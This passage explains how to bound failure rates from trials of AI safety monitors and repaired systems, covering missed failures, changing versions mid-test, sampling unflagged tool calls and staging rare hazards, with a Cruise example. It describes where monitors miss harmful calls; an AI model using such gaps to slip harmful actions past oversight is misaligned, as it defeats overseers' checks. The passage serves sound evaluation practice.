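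The bound on the failure rate assumes that every failure in the trials is recognised. If the person or program judging the trials notices only half of the failures, 300 apparently clean trials support a bound of 2 percent instead of 1 percent.

The monitor has to stay the same during the trials, and the developer has to set the number of trials in advance. A developer who finds a failure at trial 120, repairs it and carries on to 300 has tested the new version only 180 times. Trying several versions and keeping the one that passes is also misleading. If five versions each have a true failure rate of 1 percent, there is about a 22 percent chance that at least one gets through 300 trials without a failure.

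The rule also shows why the silent trial is poor at finding misses. In the earlier example, a monitor flagged about 209 of 10,000 tool calls and missed one harmful call among the remaining 9,791. If a reviewer checks 300 of those at random and finds nothing wrong, the upper bound is 1 percent, so nearly 100 of the unflagged calls could still be harmful. The reviewer will learn more by checking calls that scored just below the threshold and calls that users later complained about or reversed, although a sample chosen this way can't be used to estimate the overall rate.

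Waiting for a very rare failure to recur is too slow a way to test a repair. Cruise estimated that collisions like its one in San Francisco happen at most once in 10 million miles. Showing that a repair had brought the rate below that would take 30 million miles without such a collision. Cruise's 950 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need about 316 days to cover that distance. Developers can avoid the wait by planting hazards, since a simulator or a test track can stage 300 such collisions in a row. These tests measure how often the system fails once the hazard is present, so the developer still has to estimate from real use how often the hazard arises.
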